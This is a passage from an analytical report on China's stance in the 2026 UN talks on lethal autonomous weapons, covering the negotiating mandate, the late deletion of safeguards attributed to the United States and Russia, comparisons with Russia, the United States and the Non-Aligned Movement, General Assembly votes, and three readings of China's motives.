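| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate | An instrument |

Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By 2:00 they had given up any promise that the instrument would be binding, and Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

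NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that countries now have two years to propose rules, which may be binding or voluntary. Negotiators told NPR this was better than nothing. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to start work immediately.

In 2026 the parties returned to the 2021 mandate's verb, "elaborate", but the task advanced from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating "an instrument". Under the 2026 mandate, states can propose either a protocol or voluntary guidelines.

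The new mandate no longer includes the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", so there is no longer a guarantee that the instrument will ban anything. This ought to matter to China, which in 2022 proposed an instrument to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons.

### China's position during the conference

China's position that week is poorly documented. Løvold does not mention China in his account of the closed bargaining on the last night. The Guardian reportedly listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, but this does not show which of the two positions China held. Without a Chinese statement or working paper from the conference to confirm either, the listing is weak evidence.

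Campaigners' tallies do not show whether China would have accepted the word "negotiate". Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument midway through the conference. In the same week, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cited the coalition's overall figure of 130 countries, which is more than the number of CCW parties. Such tallies record a yes or a no, but China's answer has been yes with a condition. Its inclusion would show only how campaigners classified that answer.

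Indirect evidence suggests that China did not lead the opposition. The coalition's director told Edwards that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, and she named the United States, Israel and Russia. On 29 October, five states voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, and China was not one of them.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a September dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to delete safeguards from the GGE's text on the last day, including a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. China probably wanted readers to see the United States and Russia as the obstacles, but the dispatch did not mention what China had done in those talks, so it does not show that China argued against the deletions.

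China's September call for a "mutually acceptable mandate" does not show what it wanted in November, because under the consensus rule any mandate that passes is mutually acceptable in the sense that no party objects. The text of 3:30 on Saturday met that standard, and Schialer's draft would have met it too if Russia had agreed. Because the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, China could accept the mandate without saying whether conditions were ripe for negotiating a treaty.

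## Where China stands beside Russia, the United States and the non-aligned states

China and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states, both want a treaty. But China is closer to Russia and the United States on what the treaty should ban and when negotiations should start.

| Question | China | Russia | United States | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law? | Yes, when conditions are ripe | No | No, guidelines on existing law | Yes |
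| Width of a ban | Only weapons with all five characteristics | No new ban | Nothing beyond what IHL forbids | Bans and regulations, with members split on width |
| Human control | Humans can suspend the weapon at any time | Necessary, but each state decides its form | Control and human judgement as means of complying with IHL | Human involvement in decisions to use force |
| Forum | CCW | CCW | CCW | CCW |
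| Mandate sought in September 2026 | A "mutually acceptable" one | Discussion | Several years of expert work | Negotiation |

The NAM column gives the majority view. Some members disagree with parts of it, India most of all.

### Russia

Russia argues that IHL already covers every weapon, so a new ban would add nothing and might rule out useful technology. It told the committee preparing the Review Conference that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm done in war, according to the United Nations transcript. It called human control an important means of complying with IHL, but said states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control themselves.

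Austria objected at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. That objection also applies to China's position, which would let each country set its own rules for every autonomous weapon outside the narrow ban China proposes. In practice, China and Russia differ over only one class of weapon, which few armies would want. They differ more on the law, because China accepts that existing law may not be enough and Russia does not.

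### The United States

The United States already opposed a treaty before 2025, but it took part in drafting rules. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Japan and others in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, with prohibitions derived from existing international humanitarian law. That year it also voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. By late 2025 it was voting against such resolutions.

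Its position hardened further in the six months before September 2026, according to a senior diplomat cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported it.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Chinese dispatch by 谭. The existing directive, from 2023, contained several provisions similar to those that American diplomats reportedly got removed from the GGE's text in September. The United States may have expected to drop these provisions at home, or it may have been willing to keep them as national policy but not to accept them as an international commitment. The second explanation fits its long-standing preference for non-binding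 measures.

After the GGE adopted its report, the United States told the preparatory committee that the group needed a multi-year mandate, more sessions and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical issues. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to these weapons, which it said would help with writing an instrument and build confidence in the meantime.

### The Non-Aligned Movement

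NAM called for a legally binding instrument in a working paper that Venezuela submitted to the GGE on its behalf in 2018. China is only an observer in the movement, so NAM's statements do not commit it.

The statement Algeria delivered for the African parties to the CCW on 31 August 2026 is a more recent guide to the majority view, since nearly all African states belong to NAM. According to the United Nations transcript, the group wanted to combine prohibitions with restrictions and called the draft a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It also wanted human judgement to precede and inform control, so that decisions to use force stay subject to "meaningful human involvement". China asks for less in its papers, which require only that a human be able to suspend an attack.

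Other members went further than the African Group. Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people. Cuba wanted meaningful human control at every stage, including the selection of targets and the attack.

Pakistan, also a NAM member, responded most directly to China's view that states must agree on scope before they negotiate. It argued that no CCW instrument had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and that states refine such descriptions "through negotiation and through practice".

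India took a different line from most of NAM. It asked the preparatory committee for a mandate to "continue deliberations" and warned against stigmatising new technology. Like China, it stressed the technology's peaceful uses. China could also endorse the African Group's reservation that new measures should not stop states from lawfully acquiring technology they need for their defence.

### Joint statements

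China has not joined the main joint statements in favour of negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2025). China was not one of the 42, and a month later it was still asking for consensus on scope before negotiations.

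Brazil made a similar statement on 31 August 2026, this time for 39 parties including itself. Nigeria and Thailand, both observer states, associated themselves with it. The 39 included France, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, but not China, Russia or the United States.

By then, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the text. China did not say this when it spoke on 31 August or when it addressed the preparatory committee the following week.

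### The September 2026 drafting dispute

The draft that the GGE took up on 31 August contained many practical safeguards. Nigeria welcomed some of them: limits on targets, the ability to deactivate a weapon in time, testing, and requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

Some delegations pressed publicly for weaker wording. Turkey complained that the draft increasingly used "must" where earlier versions had "should". It wanted to restore a sentence stating that human control does not mean constant direct control, and to have the text require only adequate predictability and reliability.

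On 3 September the Chair made the first large cut, removing a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward, and Belgium said it could not be diluted any further.

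Russia called the revised draft "another step in the right direction" but said it needed fine-tuning. The United States said the remaining work was mostly "a technical exercise" to make sure the text stated the law correctly. China did not speak before the lunch break, when at least eight delegations were still waiting to speak.

Much larger changes followed on the last day. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for about 15 hours, in a closed session with the cameras off. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's report, they removed three safeguards:

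- a requirement that the weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a duty to take ethical considerations into account when using them
- a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. On the day, two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Two diplomats also said that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft.

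The public transcripts support this account of what was removed from the text, but not of who removed it. Panama told the preparatory committee that the report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed other gaps, including the absence of limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Neither named the states responsible. The United States said the group had needed more time on some issues, such as when states should review a modified weapon.

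China's known requests concerned the scope of the text. On 31 August it asked to delete one sentence from the characterisation of LAWS and to add that such weapons are designed to kill people. The Chair warned that removing parts of the paragraph would "tear apart the text". Russia was more accommodating on that subparagraph, accepting its substance and cautioning that amendments would upset a delicate balance.

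Like China, Israel and India favored defining LAWS by their design. Israel proposed replacing "can" with "designed to", and India preferred that wording but did not insist on it. Norway replied that referring to an intention to kill would limit the text to weapons aimed at people. It added that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armies can use for different purposes, and that the designer's intention is hard to prove.

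There is no public evidence that China asked for the last-day deletions or resisted them. It had grounds to resist at least two, because in its 2022 working paper it said that humans must be able to use acceptable weapons in a "reliable" manner, and gave priority to ethical norms. China nevertheless accepted a report without these safeguards and a week later welcomed its adoption. That does not prove it wanted them removed, because if it had blocked the report, it would also have lost the characterisation and the provisions on human control.

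### Votes in the General Assembly

China has not voted against any of the Assembly's four resolutions on LAWS. The table shows the votes in the disarmament committee, where states first decide on each text.

| Year | Main request | States voting against | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | That the Secretary-General collect states' views and report on them | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | Abstained |
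| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Not against |
| 2025 | That the CCW parties complete the elements with a view to negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained, according to Mako |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Not against |

Russia opposed all four resolutions, while the United States voted in favour in 2023 but against in 2025. Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement voted in favour, but several, including India and North Korea, voted against.

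A wish to keep the subject in the CCW explains China's abstention in 2023 better than its view that conditions were not yet ripe. The resolution asked only for a report, but that report would give the General Assembly a role. China still took part in the Assembly's consultations in May 2025, speaking on the first day, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

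The 2025 and 2026 resolutions went further by calling for negotiations. Løvold reported that the 2026 text passed on 29 October with 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. China was not among the five opponents, but that alone does not show that it supported negotiations. A vote in favour would have endorsed them more clearly than anything China told the preparatory committee in September.

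### The disputes over observers

Russia has repeatedly used the rules of procedure to restrict organisations that attend the talks as observers. On 31 August 2026 it agreed to confirm the rules only on condition that observers did not "politicise" the work or accuse states, and said it would treat the decision as void if they did. The Chair noted Russia's remarks and no other delegation asked to speak, so China neither supported nor opposed the condition in that meeting.

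The dispute grew on 12 and 13 November, when two annual meetings under existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted their whole speaking segment stopped if any state complained that observers had broken Russia's conditions. Its main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

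Ireland called Russia's conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany, Panama, Britain and the United States also objected. The United States thus worked with Russia on the text but not on procedure. Løvold does not report that China took either side, and as far as the public record shows, it kept out of these disputes. It still had an interest in their outcome, because a delay over procedure also delayed any decision on the mandate.

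### Three readings of China's motives

Kania argued in 2018 that China was being strategically ambiguous, which let it support a ban in public while keeping its military options open. Mako made a similar criticism in 2026, arguing that China's narrow criteria leave out many weapons that it is developing. Much of China's record is consistent with these criticisms. It has never set thresholds for its two vaguest criteria, autonomy and evolution, and on 31 August 2026 it also tried to narrow the characterisation of LAWS.

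This reading accounts for China's military options staying open, but it accounts less well for how China kept them open. In its statement of 31 August, China specified what it wanted to exclude and gave missiles as an example. A narrow ban keeps military options open even when its wording is clear. China also accepted a characterisation much broader than its own 2018 list, which a state relying on ambiguity had reason to resist.

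One reading is that China sincerely supports a narrow ban. It has endorsed a binding instrument since 2016, which neither Russia nor the United States has done. A narrow ban would also suit China, because its military leaders value central control and would have little use for a weapon that nobody can stop. China joined the September consensus even after losing both its amendments.

But China has done little to bring a ban closer. It abstained in 2023 and 2025, did not join Brazil's joint statements and submitted no working paper to the GGE in 2026. Its conduct is consistent with sincerely supporting a treaty without giving it much priority, but harder to reconcile with believing that the world needs the ban soon.

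China may support a treaty because it expects Russia and the United States to prevent one. It would then gain credit with members of the Non-Aligned Movement, most of whom want a treaty, without having to accept any limits. Unlike the other two powers, China avoided open opposition, and its state news agency relayed reports that blamed them for weakening the text.

China's public amendments of 31 August suggest that it was not relying on others to block a treaty, since it would then have had little reason to argue over the treaty's scope. Its silence in the disputes over observers is also weak evidence of a strategy, because many states that sincerely want a treaty said nothing either.

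In March 2026 Mako forecast that China would not shift its position that year. He was largely right about the treaty itself: in September China asked only for a mutually acceptable mandate and did not declare that conditions were ripe. China did move on the characterisation, but gave up little by doing so. The forecast does not help much in choosing between the three readings, since all of them predict little change while Russia and the United States opposed a treaty. The readings would differ if those two countries agreed to negotiate. If China wanted a narrow ban, it would then propose text for one, but if it had relied on others to block a treaty, it would have to accept limits or start objecting itself.
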